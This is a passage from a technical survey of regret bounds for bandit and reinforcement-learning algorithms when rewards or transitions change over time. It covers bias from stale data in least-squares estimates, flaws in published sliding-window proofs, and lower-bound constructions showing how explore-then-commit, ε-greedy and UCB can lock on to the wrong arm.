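In an episodic environment, H replaces D. A learner that ends up in the wrong state can lose at most the reward of the remaining steps, because the next episode begins from a start state again. In a finite environment, a change in transition probabilities can therefore cause up to H times as much loss as an equal change in rewards. The proof multiplies the summed bias by another factor of H as it carries errors from step to step. Suppose a reward changes by c at every step of the episode and the learner pools all its data. Then V = Hc, and the linear term is of order HcT. The direct argument for errors in rewards gave at most 2cT, so for long episodes the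 general proof overstates the possible loss by a factor that grows with H.

*Regret for Age-of-Information Scheduling under Non-Stationary Channels* (2026), from a different field, concerns a learner that schedules transmissions over changing channels to keep the receiver's information recent. The learner works in blocks, and its regret bound contains the same product of block length, total variation, and a limit on the range of the bias function.

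| Proof | Data in use | Term due to change | The same term with all data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ortner and colleagues | All | 2T(V_r + D V_p) | 2T(V_r + D V_p) |
| Gajane and colleagues | Last W steps | 2LW | 2LT |
| Domingues and colleagues | Last W episodes | Order of WVH | Order of KVH |
| *Regret for Age-of-Information Scheduling under Non-Stationary Channels* | Blocks of W steps | Order of WV × range of the bias function | Order of TV × range of the bias function |

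*Efficient Learning in Non-Stationary Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2020) uses a similar construction for learners that fit a linear model to their data. The learner tracks the values of a "weighted average MDP" rather than those of the current environment. The error at each step includes biases in the rewards and transitions. The estimated value of the next state is also biased, so the proof has to carry that bias through the whole episode.

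### Why an upper bound cannot show failure

The terms in the table all come from upper bounds, which even a learner with zero regret would satisfy. Showing that pooling causes linear regret requires a lower bound or a direct calculation.

The upper bound is also vacuous for large changes. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so regret over T steps can't exceed T. The variation term in Ortner and colleagues' bound reaches T once V_r is 0.5, which takes a single reward change of 0.5. With D = 10, it also reaches T once V_p is 0.05, which happens when a probability of 0.025 moves from one next state to another.

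Suppose one action always gives 0.9 and another rises from 0 to 0.5 halfway through. The variation term is T, but the stale data cause no loss because the first action is always the best.

The size of the change can also matter far less than the bound suggests. In the earlier example with two actions, the learner lost 135 after the change whether the second action's value rose by 0.4 or by 0.8, although the variation term is twice as large for the 0.8 rise. The regret in this example therefore does not scale with the norm of the bias, even though the bound does.

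The same is true of the growth with T. For a change of 0.6 after 500 rounds, the earlier calculation gave a summed bias of about 2,280 by round 1,000,000. The method of Domingues and colleagues would give 599,700, because it leaves out the falling share of stale data and applies the full 0.6 to each of the 999,500 later rounds. For a change halfway through, the method gives 0.3T and the actual sum is about 0.21T, so the summed bias does grow linearly with T and the bound on it is fairly close.

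The theorem of Ortner and colleagues is informative when the total change is very small. If V_r + D V_p is at most $1/\sqrt{T}$, the variation term is at most $2\sqrt{T}$, which is less than the noise term. A learner can then pool all its data and keep the usual guarantee. As a step towards their result on restarts, Ortner and colleagues apply the theorem to stretches short enough to contain little change.

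The constants are too large for the bound to predict regret in an experiment. With two states, two actions, D = 10 and δ = 0.05, the noise term alone exceeds T until T reaches about 49 million steps. At a billion steps it is still 24% of T. Theorists use such bounds mainly to compare rates of growth, which constants do not affect.

Upper and lower bounds for the same problem can grow at different rates. *Natural Policy Gradient for Average Reward Non-Stationary RL* (2025) gives an upper bound for one kind of learner and a lower bound of order $(SAV)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ for every learner. The upper bound is larger, and the paper attributes the gap partly to the analysis. Even in a fixed environment, the best known guarantee for a comparable learner is of order $T^{3/4}$, although other learners achieve $\sqrt{T}$. The learner's true worst-case regret lies between the two bounds. For sliding windows,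 Mendelson and Tadmor found a lower bound with the same exponent of $T$ as the upper bound, which showed that the exponent was not an artifact of the proof. They also prove lower bounds for learners that keep all their data, and those bounds can support the common claim.

In one footnote, Domingues and colleagues rely on Besbes and colleagues' lower bound for environments that keep changing. That bound applies to every learner, including those that discard old data, so it cannot explain why a learner that pools its data would do worse than others after a single change.

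## Least-squares estimates: a bias larger than the change

The learners in the worked examples so far keep a separate average for each action. A learner with thousands of actions cannot try each one often, so many algorithms assume that rewards follow a shared pattern. In a linear bandit, each action has d known numbers, its features x, and its mean reward is the weighted sum

$$x^\top\theta = x_1\theta_1 + \dots + x_d\theta_d.$$

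The weights θ are unknown and the same for every action. In *A Simple Approach for Non-stationary Linear Bandits*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2021) give the example of a recommender system whose weights describe customers' interests, which can shift over time. Because the weights are shared, observing one action changes the estimates for all the others, so an old observation can distort the estimate for an action the learner has never tried.

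The learner usually estimates the weights by least squares, which means choosing the weights with the smallest sum of squared prediction errors. Let $M_{old}$ be the sum of the matrices $xx^\top$ over all observations before a change, and $M_{new}$ the same sum over those after it. These matrices record how much the learner has seen of each combination of features. If the weights jump from $\theta_{old}$ to $\theta_{new}$, the expected estimate is

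$$(M_{old}+M_{new})^{-1}(M_{old}\,\theta_{old}+M_{new}\,\theta_{new}),$$

and subtracting $\theta_{new}$ gives the bias

$$(M_{old}+M_{new})^{-1}M_{old}\,(\theta_{old}-\theta_{new}).$$

With a single feature that always equals 1, the two matrices are the counts $n_0$ and $n$, and the formula gives the bias of a plain average, which is the change times the stale share. With more features, the stale share becomes a matrix, and multiplying the change by that matrix can give a bias larger than the change.

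### A courier and four road segments

A courier drives trips over one or more of four road segments and records only the total time of each trip. The features are 1 for each segment used and 0 for the others, and the weights are the segment times. At first, each segment takes 5 minutes and every trip covers all four, so the total is always 20 minutes. Then every segment slows to 5.5 minutes. From then on, the courier drives segments 2, 3 and 4 on separate trips and never drives segment 1.

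Least squares can fit all these records exactly. It gives 5.5 minutes for segments 2, 3 and 4, and 20 − 16.5 = 3.5 minutes for segment 1. Segment 1 used to take 5 minutes and now takes 5.5, so its estimate has moved in the wrong direction.

The norm of a change in the weights is the square root of the sum of its squares, so four changes of 0.5 have norm 1. The bias is 2 in one weight and zero in the others, so its norm is 2. No number of extra trips on segments 2, 3 and 4 would reduce it. In general, if a change of norm 1 is spread evenly over d weights, each weight moves by $1/\sqrt d$ and their sum by $\sqrt d$. The old data determine only the sum, and the new data determine every weight except the first. Least squares therefore puts the whole change in the sum on the first weight, which gives a bias of norm $\sqrt d$.

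The time lost to this bias depends on the direction of the error. Suppose a side street can replace segment 1 and takes 4 minutes. The courier expects segment 1 to take 3.5 minutes, drives it, and loses 1.5 minutes compared with the side street. With 100 trips of each kind in the records, the error after m such trips is 2/(1 + m/25) minutes, so the courier makes the mistake nine times before switching to the side street.

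The opposite error, an overestimate, can persist because it keeps the courier off the segment. If every segment's time had dropped to 4.5 minutes, the estimate for segment 1 would be 20 − 13.5 = 6.5 minutes. A courier with a 6-minute side street would take it every day, lose 1.5 minutes each time, and never learn that segment 1 had become faster. A courier who had kept the old figure of 5 minutes would have chosen correctly. A confidence bonus gives little protection, because after 100 trips of each kind it is as small as it would be after 25 trips on segment 1 alone.

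### The gap in the published proofs

In the courier's case, the matrix that multiplies the change has ones in its first row and zeros elsewhere. Its eigenvalues, the factors by which it scales vectors without changing their direction, are 0 and 1. A symmetric matrix with these eigenvalues could not lengthen any vector, but this matrix is not symmetric, and it stretches an evenly spread change by a factor of $\sqrt d$.

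A 2019 paper by Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu on sliding windows for linear bandits overlooked the difference. Its proof took the bias to be no larger than the sum of the changes inside the window, which is true of plain averages. In *Efficient Learning in Non-Stationary Linear Markov Decision Processes*, Touati and Vincent point out the error. The 2019 proof showed that the matrix has the same eigenvalues as a well-behaved symmetric one and wrongly concluded that it behaves equally well. Their counterexample has two features, one old observation of the action (1, 0) and one new observation of (1, 1). With the usual small penalty on large weights, a change of 1 in the first weight moves the estimate of that weight by 0.4 and the estimate of the other, which did not change, by −0.2.

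Three later papers repeated the argument. One was by Russac, Vernade and Cappé (2019), in *Weighted Linear Bandits for Non-Stationary Environments*, whose learner discounts old data. Another was the original version of the paper by Zhao and colleagues, whose learner restarts on a schedule. Touati and Vincent credit Peng Zhao with noticing the gap. They published a repair, and Zhao and Lijun Zhang published the same one independently soon afterwards. The repaired bound on the bias is the sum of the changes times

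$$\sqrt{\frac{dW}{\lambda}},$$

where W is the length of the window or restart period and λ the strength of the penalty on large weights.

The bias can actually grow with W. Suppose the learner takes an action with features (1, 0) n times before a change, and n times after it takes an action rotated from the first by an angle of $\sqrt{2\lambda/n}$. For n = 10,000 and λ = 1, the angle is 0.8 degrees. If the first weight changes by 1, the rewards of these nearly identical actions differ by about 1. The actions differ almost entirely in the second feature, so least squares attributes the difference in reward to that feature, and its estimate of the second weight is off by about 35. For other values of n and λ in this example, the error is about $\sqrt{n/8\lambda}$ times the change, so it grows with the square root of n.

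The repair weakened the guarantees on regret. For a learner that restarts every W rounds, Zhao and colleagues prove a bound of order

$$\sqrt d\,W^{3/2}V + \frac{dT}{\sqrt W},$$

where V now adds up the norms of the changes in θ. The earlier analyses had WV in the first term. With the best choice of W, the bound is of order $d^{7/8}V^{1/4}T^{3/4}$ instead of $d^{2/3}V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. For V = 1 and a million rounds, leaving out d, that is about 31,600 instead of 10,000. Touati and Vincent obtain the same exponent for episodes of H steps, with regret of order $d^{5/4}H^2V^{1/4}K^{3/4}$.

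Proofs that count abrupt changes avoid this problem. *Self-Concordant Analysis of Generalized Linear Bandits with Forgetting* (2020) multiplies the number of changes by the number of rounds the learner needs to forget old data, so the size of the bias in those rounds does not matter. Its regret bound is of order $T^{2/3}$ in the worst case.

Cheung and his co-authors kept their $T^{2/3}$ rate in a revised version by assuming that the actions are orthogonal. Each observation then gives information about only one direction, so least squares reduces to separate averages. According to Touati and Vincent, Wei and Luo were the first to reach $T^{2/3}$ without that assumption, in 2021. Their algorithm detects change by running copies of a learner built for fixed environments, for different lengths of time on a randomised schedule. Cheung and his co-authors had proved that every algorithm has regret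 of at least order $d^{2/3}V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ in some environment, so no method can improve the worst-case exponent of $T$. Touati and Vincent left open whether forgetting old data by a fixed rule can also reach $T^{2/3}$.

### Can a tiny change cause linear regret?

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, study linear MDPs, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear in the features. They say that a learner unaware of change can incur linear regret once the total variation is of order $1/\sqrt T$, where $T$ is the number of steps. For a million steps, $1/\sqrt T$ is 0.001. For linear bandits, they say the threshold is a constant that does not depend on $T$. They attribute the difference to planning, since an error at one step of an episode spreads to the others.

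The remark rests on an upper bound. For a learner that restarts every W steps and makes no allowance for change, the paper's bound contains a term of order $VW^{3/2}$, ignoring d and H. If the learner never restarts, W = T, and the term exceeds T once V exceeds $1/\sqrt T$, so the bound guarantees nothing. The paper's lower bound, which holds for every learner, is of order $V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, or only $\sqrt T$ when $V = 1/\sqrt T$. The repaired bandit bound also contains $W^{3/2}$, and a bandit has no later steps for errors to reach, so planning does not explain the difference from bandits either.

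The two nearly identical actions can produce a bad case. Suppose the run has three stretches of a million rounds each. In the first, the only available action is (1, 0). The first weight then falls by 0.03, and in the second stretch the only available action is the slightly rotated one. In the third, the learner chooses between (0, 1), which has an average reward of 0.5, and (0, 0), which gives no reward.

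The old data make the estimate for (0, 1) about 10.6 too low. With noise of standard deviation 1, the usual confidence bonus is only about 5, so the action's score is far below zero. The learner therefore chooses the worthless action a million times, for a regret of 500,000. The change needed to cause this failure shrinks like $\sqrt{\ln T/T}$ as the run gets longer, so the remark is right up to a logarithmic factor, at least when someone else decides which actions are available.

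A learner that knew the variation V could account for the bias by widening its bonus, without discarding any data. Zhou and colleagues show that widening the bonus in proportion to V times the square root of the number of observations reduces the term $VW^{3/2}$ to VW. In the example, the wider bonus would lead the learner to try (0, 1), and about forty tries would reduce the error below 0.5. When V is no more than $1/\sqrt T$, the extra width is at most a constant times the usual bonus, so a learner with a slightly wider bonus can pool all its data and keep regret of order $\sqrt T$.

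### Models that are wrong from the start

A linear model can also be wrong in an environment that never changes. In a misspecified linear bandit, each action's mean reward is within ε of a weighted sum of its features, but no weights fit exactly. Old data cause a similar error after a change, because they disagree with the current weights by a limited amount. Unlike this error, misspecification does not go away if the learner waits.

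With a separate average for each action, errors of size b add at most 2b regret per choice. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, show that the regret can be larger when the estimates are built from features. The number of almost perpendicular directions that fit in d dimensions grows exponentially with d. In their example, each action has one of these directions as its feature vector, and one action gives reward 1 while all the others give 0. Weights that point along the good action's direction predict 1 for it and at most ε for every other action, so the model's error is at most ε for every action. The learner still has to search through the actions one by one, because every action except the good one gives the same reward.

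They prove that finding an action within δ of the best can take at least

$$\tfrac12\exp\!\left(\frac{d-1}{8}\Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}\Big)^2\right)$$

tries, even without noise. With 801 features and δ = 2ε, that is 36 billion. If the learner accepts a loss of about 82ε, roughly $2\varepsilon\sqrt{2d}$, then about 6,100 well-chosen actions are enough. The choice of actions matters because least squares is accurate only if the data cover all directions evenly. With the best design, the error in any predicted reward is at most $\varepsilon(1+\sqrt{2d})$, whereas the two nearly identical actions had an error that grew with the amount of data.

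The factor $\sqrt d$ does not appear in ordinary prediction, where test cases come from the same distribution as the training data and only the average error matters. A bandit learner looks for the action with the highest estimate, so it tends to choose actions whose estimates have the largest errors.

Zanette, Lazaric and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error*, turn this into a lower bound on regret. For every algorithm there is a misspecified environment in which regret over K one-step episodes is at least of order

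$$d\sqrt K + \sqrt d\,\varepsilon K.$$

The last term is linear in K and proportional to the size of the error. A version of the UCB rule for linear models, with a bonus widened by $\varepsilon\sqrt k$ in episode k, matches the bound up to logarithmic factors if it is given ε. Large errors do not last because trying an unfamiliar action corrects a bad prediction about it, as Zanette and colleagues explain, but the courier on the 6-minute side street never makes that correction.

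Two years before that line of work began, *Misspecified Linear Bandits* (Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan, 2017) showed that a single action whose reward departs from the linear model can make regret grow linearly. Suppose an algorithm has regret of order $d\sqrt T$, up to logarithms, on every exactly linear problem. On such a problem with about $\sqrt T$ actions, it can make only about $\sqrt T$ bad choices, so it tries some action no more than a few times. If that action's reward were raised enough to make it the best, the algorithm would have almost no data on it and would behave much as before, so its regret would be linear in $T$.

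They also prove that the standard optimistic algorithm can fail with only two actions, whose features are 1 and 2. Suppose the actions are roads of 1 and 2 kilometres, and the longer one takes less time, so the rewards are −1 and −0.5. A learner that assumes travel time is proportional to length estimates a negative weight from either road, so it settles on the shorter one and gets 0.5 less reward each time.

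As with separate averages, a large enough gap between the best action and the rest removes the loss. *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2023) finds that the gap must be about $\sqrt d$ times ε. With a larger gap, the paper's algorithm has regret that, with high probability, does not grow with the number of rounds. The paper also proves that no algorithm can learn efficiently when the gap is smaller. Its algorithm fits the weights only to observations of actions whose estimates are still uncertain. The effect of misspecification on the estimate grows with the square root of the number of observations used, so leaving out redundant ones limits it.

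*No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* proves regret of order $\sqrt T$ when each action's error is at most a fraction ρ of its gap. The standard optimistic algorithm achieves this if ρ is at most of order $1/(d\sqrt{\ln T})$, and an algorithm that eliminates actions in phases tolerates ρ of order $1/\sqrt d$ for any T. In the proof, the loss from misspecification in each round is at most a fraction of the regret, so it cannot dominate. The condition requires the best action to have no error, because its gap is zero. Stale data rarely meet this requirement, since an action that has just become the best is usually the one whose old record is most wrong.

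### What dropping old data can repair

After a change, the rewards are again an exact weighted sum of the features, with new weights. A learner that drops its old data can estimate those weights without bias, though with more noise. The lower bound of order $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ per round is for misspecified bandits, where fresh data contain the same error as old data, so it does not apply to a learner that drops its old data after a change. It also does not prove that a learner keeping all its data must fail, because the environments in the proof never change.

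If the courier dropped the old trips, segment 1 would have no estimate and therefore a large confidence bonus, so an optimistic courier would drive it and learn how long it takes.

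## Lower-bound proofs: environments built to defeat a learner

A lower-bound proof starts from a learner's rule and constructs an environment in which that rule does badly. Whoever writes the proof knows the rule, so they can choose rewards that work against it and make the change happen at the worst moment. The environment may therefore be very unusual.

Mendelson and Tadmor prove such bounds for three learners that keep all their data: explore-then-commit, ε-greedy and UCB. Each environment in these proofs changes once and has deterministic rewards between 0 and 1, so reward noise cannot explain the failures. They call the mechanism "belief inertia" because it takes many new observations to overturn an average of many old ones.

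### Learners that only compare averages

Let m be the number of times explore-then-commit tries each of the A arms before it settles on one. In the proof, one arm pays 1 during the trial period and all the others pay 0. As soon as the trial period ends, that arm drops to 0 and another arm rises to 1. The learner has already committed, so it loses 1 in each of the remaining T − Am rounds. It also lost 1 in each of the (A − 1)m trial rounds that it spent on the other arms. The total is T − m, and because m cannot exceed T/A, the regret is at least

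$$\left(1-\frac1A\right)T.$$

Stale data cause only part of this loss. With two arms, a million rounds and m = 1,000, the total loss is 999,000, of which 998,000 comes after the change. With m = 500,000, the trial period fills the whole run, so the change never takes effect and the loss of 500,000 comes entirely from exploring.

The worst-case regret of ε-greedy is at least T/8 for every exploration probability ε. The proof uses two environments, one for very small ε and one for larger ε.

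If ε is very small, the change comes right after the learner has tried every arm once. Arm 1 paid 1 and the others paid 0, and from then on arm 2 pays 1 and the others pay 0. Arm 1's average falls towards zero but never reaches it, so it stays above the other averages and the learner keeps choosing arm 1. Only a random try, which hits arm 2 with probability ε/A in each round, can end this. The expected loss is at least

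$$\frac{T}{1+\varepsilon T/A}.$$

With two arms, a million rounds and ε = 10⁻⁶, that is about 667,000. The learner has only one stale observation of each arm, so the problem is that it rarely explores.

For larger ε, the proof uses the earlier example in which one arm's reward rises from 0 to 1 halfway through while another's is always 0.5. In at least half of all runs, the improved arm's average never overtakes 0.5. With two arms, such a run loses 0.5 in almost every round of the second half, so the loss averages about T/8 over all runs. Random tries of the improved arm reduce that loss a little, but the learner made as many of them, on average, in the first half, when that arm was the worse one, and those lost more reward than the later ones gain.

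A learner with a constant ε has linear regret even in a fixed environment, because it never stops making random choices. The theorem is therefore most informative when ε shrinks as the horizon grows. With ε = $1/\sqrt T$ and a million rounds, ε-greedy has regret of about 250 in a fixed environment with rewards of 0.5 and 0. If the environment changes once, its regret can be 125,000 or more.

### How UCB locks on to the wrong arm

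UCB is harder to defeat because its confidence bonus makes it return to arms it has tried less often than the others. The proof exploits this bonus to build an environment in which UCB performs poorly.

All arms pay 0 at first. Every average is then 0, so an arm's score is just its bonus, and the learner always picks the arm it has tried least. It goes round the arms in turn until it has tried each of them $n_0$ times. At that point every arm has the same score,

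$$q = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln T}{n_0}}.$$

The rewards now change so that, from here on, arm 1 gives a reward of 1 and every other arm gives exactly q. Since the scores are tied, the learner picks at random and chooses a wrong arm with probability 1 − 1/A.

Each reward of q raises that arm's average and each try lowers its bonus. After n such rewards, let $u^2 = n_0/(n_0+n)$ be the stale share of the arm's data. Its average is $q(1-u^2)$ and its bonus is $qu$, so its score is

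$$q\,(1+u-u^2).$$

Because u lies between 0 and 1, u is larger than $u^2$ and the score is always above q. The learner hasn't touched arm 1 since the change, so arm 1's score is still q. The learner therefore picks the wrong arm again, and the same comparison holds in every later round. It loses 1 − q each time, and its expected regret is at least

$$\left(1-\frac1A\right)(T-An_0)(1-q).$$

A longer old phase makes q smaller, which increases the loss per round but leaves fewer rounds in which to lose. With a good compromise, Mendelson and Tadmor obtain

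$$\left(1-\frac1A\right)T\left(1-\Big(\frac{2A\ln T}{T}\Big)^{1/3}\right)\left(1-\Big(\frac{4A\ln T}{T}\Big)^{1/3}\right).$$

This bound exceeds 0.3(1 − 1/A)T whenever T > 32A ln T, which for two arms holds from about 380 rounds on. As T grows, it approaches (1 − 1/A)T, the same as for explore-then-commit.

For two arms and a million rounds, the formula gives about 458,000. In the proof, $n_0$ can be between about 12,000 and 19,000, so the old phase takes up 2.4% to 3.8% of the horizon. With $n_0$ = 12,000, q is 0.048, and the wrong arm's score changes as follows.

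| New tries of the wrong arm | Stale share of its data | Its average | Its bonus | Its score | Arm 1's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 0.0480 | 0.0480 | 0.0480 |
| 12,000 | 50% | 0.0240 | 0.0339 | 0.0579 | 0.0480 |
| 36,000 | 25% | 0.0360 | 0.0240 | 0.0600 | 0.0480 |
| 976,000 | 1.2% | 0.0474 | 0.0053 | 0.0527 | 0.0480 |

A learner that picks the wrong arm at the tie loses about 929,000. One that picks arm 1 receives a reward of 1, which raises arm 1's score, so it stays with arm 1 and loses nothing. The average of the two losses is about 465,000, slightly above the formula's value because the formula rounds down, which keeps the lower bound valid.

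By the end, the old data are a tiny share of everything the learner has observed, but they are 100% of its data on arm 1. Its estimate for that arm therefore stays at 0, although the true value is 1.

### Does the lock-in survive noise?

The wrong arm's score is only about 0.000002 above arm 1's after the first new reward, so the construction is easy to break. Suppose the wrong arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.048 and 0 otherwise, which leaves its mean unchanged. In 95% of cases, its first reward after the change is then 0, so its score falls below arm 1's, and the learner tries arm 1, receives 1, and stays there.

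The loss is again linear in T if the wrong arm gives a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. The learner picks this arm at the tie with probability 1/2, and the first reward is 1 with probability 1/2. That reward raises the arm's score enough that the learner would keep choosing it through about 40 rewards of 0 in a row, by which time more rewards of 1 have almost certainly arrived. The learner then loses 0.5 on average in each of 976,000 rounds. This happens in about a quarter of runs, so the expected loss is about 122,000, roughly a quarter of the loss without noise in the wrong arm's rewards.

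### A learner that does not know the horizon

Many versions of UCB use the current round t in the bonus instead of the horizon T. The score of a neglected arm then rises slowly with t, so the learner eventually returns to it. Mendelson and Tadmor show that the same environment still produces the same loss by round T. Using t instead of T makes the logarithm smaller, which shrinks all bonuses by the same factor but leaves the wrong arm's average unchanged, so that arm stays ahead in every round up to T.

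The lead does run out after round T. In the example with $n_0$ = 12,000, this learner tries arm 1 again after about 4.4 million rounds, and a single reward of 1 makes it switch for good. By then it has lost about 4.2 million. "Linear worst-case regret" therefore means that for each horizon T there is an environment in which the learner loses a fixed share of T. Each longer horizon needs a new environment with a longer old phase.

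The construction also applies to UCRL, the learner in Ortner and colleagues' upper bound, if the environment has a single state. UCRL then acts like UCB with a larger bonus and fewer switches, so the same steps work with q set to that larger bonus. The widening that Ortner and colleagues add for a known amount of change does not help here, because it raises every arm's score by the same amount and does not change their order.

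### How the loss scales with the size of the bias

In these environments the rewards range up to 1, and so do the errors in the estimates. To see how the loss depends on the size of the bias, multiply every reward by b. Explore-then-commit and ε-greedy only compare averages, and comparisons don't change when every average shrinks by the same factor. Both learners make the same choices as before and lose b times as much, so their bounds become

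$$b\left(1-\frac1A\right)T \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{bT}{8}.$$

Halving the bias halves the bound because the gaps before and after the change shrink together with the bias. In the earlier example with two actions, only one reward varied, so the loss after the change was 135 whatever the size of the rise.

UCB's bonus does not shrink with the rewards, so its bound needs a separate calculation. Let arm 1 pay b after the change, and let the old phase end at T/2, so that $n_0 = T/(2A)$. The wrong arms must still pay q for the lock-in to work, and with this $n_0$

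$$q = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln T}{T/(2A)}} = 2\sqrt{\frac{A\ln T}{T}}.$$

The lock-in compares only scores that don't involve arm 1's new reward, so it holds for any b. The learner loses b − q in each of the last T/2 rounds if it picks a wrong arm at the tie, and its expected regret is at least

$$\left(1-\frac1A\right)\frac T2\left(b-2\sqrt{\frac{A\ln T}{T}}\right).$$

The table gives all three bounds for two arms and a million rounds, where q is 0.0105.

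| Size of the bias, b | Explore-then-commit | ε-greedy | UCB, old phase ending at T/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | 125,000 | 247,000 |
| 0.1 | 50,000 | 12,500 | 22,400 |
| 0.02 | 10,000 | 2,500 | 2,400 |
| 0.01 | 5,000 | 1,250 | no guarantee |

When b is large, a shorter old phase is worse for the learner, which is why the bound for b = 1 is well below 458,000. When b is small, the old phase has to be long, because after a short one the bonus is still larger than the bias and hides it. A UCB learner that knew no reward exceeds b could multiply its bonus by b, and would then lose exactly b times as much as before.

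The regret from UCB's exploration bonus can mask the loss from bias only when that loss is small. Errors of size b add at most 2b to regret per choice, so a bias of 0.01 over a million rounds can add at most about 20,000. UCB's ordinary regret in a fixed environment is of order $\sqrt{AT\ln T}$, about 5,300 here before constants. Once b is clearly larger than $\sqrt{A\ln T/T}$, the lower and upper bounds both grow in proportion to bT, so worst-case regret for these learners is linear in both the number of rounds and the size of the bias.

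### Low regret in a fixed environment has a price

Seventeen years before these constructions, Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, proved a bound that applies to every learner, including those that discard old data. Their argument relies on how rarely a learner tries an inferior arm. If it tries one only 500 times in a million rounds, there are stretches of thousands of rounds in which it hardly tries that arm, and it misses an improvement that happens then.

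The theorem compares a fixed environment, in which arm 1 is the best, with a set of changed environments. The run is a sequence of equal periods. In each changed environment, one inferior arm becomes the best for a single period and then returns to its old rewards, so there are at most two changes. Let $R$ be the learner's expected regret in the fixed environment, and $R^*$ its expected regret averaged over all possible positions of the special period. Let $g$ be the gap between arm 1 and the inferior arm in the fixed environment, and $g^*$ the lead that this arm has over arm 1 during its good period. Finally, let κ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the arm's old and new reward distributions, which measures how much one observation helps to tell them apart on average. If the learner's expected number of tries of the inferior arm in the fixed environment is between 64/(9κ) and T/(4κ),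 then

$$R^* \;\ge\; \frac{32\,g\,g^*}{27\,\kappa}\cdot\frac{T}{R}.$$

The smaller the regret without change, the larger it must be in some environment with change.

Suppose an arm pays 1 with probability 0.3, against 0.5 for the best arm, and its probability rises to 0.9 for one period. Then κ is about 1.03. A learner that tries this arm 500 times in a million rounds has a regret of 100 in the fixed environment. The proof uses a period of about 3,400 rounds, in which the learner would normally try the arm fewer than two times. The theorem's formula gives a regret of at least 918 after the change. But that formula comes from maximising an earlier inequality in the proof over the length of the period, and at the chosen length the inequality gives only about 460. The printed constant therefore appears to be about twice as large as the proof supports. The dependence on T and R does not change.

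Therefore, no learner can have regret below order $\sqrt T$ in both the changing and the unchanging environment. If its regret without change is of order $\sqrt T$, the theorem's lower bound on its regret with change is also only of order $\sqrt T$. UCB tries an inferior arm about $\ln T$ times when the gap is fixed, so its regret with change must be at least of order $T/\ln T$.

That bound is already nearly linear, and the newer constructions remove the last logarithm. They also cover cases that the older theorem misses. As Mendelson and Tadmor point out, the older theorem is informative only about learners with very low regret in a fixed environment. An ε-greedy learner with regret of order $\sqrt T$ would easily satisfy the older bound, even though it can lose T/8 after one change.

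### The least any learner can lose

Losses that every learner must suffer come from the environment, so the harm done by pooling is whatever a pooled learner loses beyond them. To find this minimum for L changes, start from the known result for a fixed environment, where every learner has a regret of at least $\sqrt{AT}/20$ in the worst case. Cut the run into L + 1 equal stretches, and in each stretch pick a new hard problem at random. Nothing learned in one stretch helps in the next, so the learner pays $\sqrt{AT/(L+1)}/20$ in each of them. The total is

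$$\frac{\sqrt{(L+1)AT}}{20}.$$

For two arms and a million rounds, the minimum is 71 without change and 100 with one change.

A limit on the total variation V leads to a different minimum because the person who builds the environment can spend V on many small changes. Suppose each stretch lasts W rounds. The hardest gap between the arms is then about $\sqrt{A/W}$, just too small for the learner to detect reliably within W rounds. Over the whole run the learner loses about $T\sqrt{A/W}$. There are T/W changes of size $\sqrt{A/W}$, and setting their total equal to V fixes the length of a stretch,

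$$W = \frac{A^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}}{V^{2/3}},$$

which gives a regret of order $(AV)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, the rate of Besbes and colleagues. With V = 1, two arms and a million rounds, W is about 12,600 and the environment changes about 80 times by roughly 0.013. A budget of V = 1 spent on a single change gives only the rate of order $\sqrt T$.

Mao and colleagues extend the argument to MDPs with episodes of H steps. They divide the run into segments, each with its own hard MDP, and change the transition probabilities between segments so that no earlier information is useful. The rewards stay the same throughout. Each hard MDP is a chain of H copies of a smaller problem, in which one action gives a slightly better chance than the others of reaching a good state. For every learner there is an environment in which regret is at least of order

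$$(SAV)^{1/3}H^{2/3}T^{2/3}.$$

In the average-reward version, the diameter D replaces H. The best learner in Mao and colleagues' paper restarts on a schedule, and its upper bound has a factor of H where the lower bound has $H^{2/3}$, so the two bounds differ by a factor of about 2.2 for episodes of ten steps. Mao and colleagues conjecture that the lower bound can be improved, because their construction changes all H copies at once and doesn't vary the transitions within an episode, although the setting allows it.

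### When good enough is the goal

Learners that need only an arm above a fixed threshold lose nothing as long as they use one. In a fixed environment that contains such an arm, the total loss can stay below a constant however long the run lasts. *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization* proves that a single change at an unknown time rules this out. In the hard environments, one of two arms is g above the threshold and the other g below it, and they swap places at each change. With L ≥ 1 changes, every learner's worst-case regret is at least of order

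$$\frac{L+1}{g}\,\ln\frac{g^2T}{L+1},$$

provided that $g^2T$ is at least 13(L + 1).

The proof places each change at one of many possible times and bounds how accurately someone could locate it from the full record of the run, even knowing the times of all the other changes. The information needed to locate it grows with the logarithm of the number of possible times. Each round provides at most $4g^2$ times the probability that the learner uses the wrong arm in that round. To supply enough information, the learner must therefore use the wrong arm about $\ln T/g^2$ times, losing g each time.

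For g = 0.1, one change and a million rounds, the expression is about 170 before constants. The paper also gives an algorithm that matches the order of this bound. Once an arm has passed the threshold, the algorithm stays with it until its average over some recent window falls clearly below the threshold. If the change times were known, the learner could restart at each one, and its total loss would not depend on T.

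Pooling all the data can give constant regret, however many changes there are, if one arm is always above the threshold and no arm ever falls from above it to below it. The learner chooses the arm with the highest average over all its data if that average reaches the threshold, and otherwise chooses at random. Stale data can make an arm look worse than it has become, but the learner already has another arm that is good enough. Mendelson and Tadmor's environment for explore-then-commit violates the condition because its best arm drops from 1 to 0.

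### Old data with an unknown bias

A learner could also try to use old data only when they are still accurate. *Leveraging (Biased) Information* (Cheung and Lyu, 2024) shows that it cannot do this without knowing something about the bias. In the paper's model, the learner receives a set of old observations before it starts, and regret accumulates only from then on. For example, a company might launch a product in Singapore when it already has sales data from the United States.

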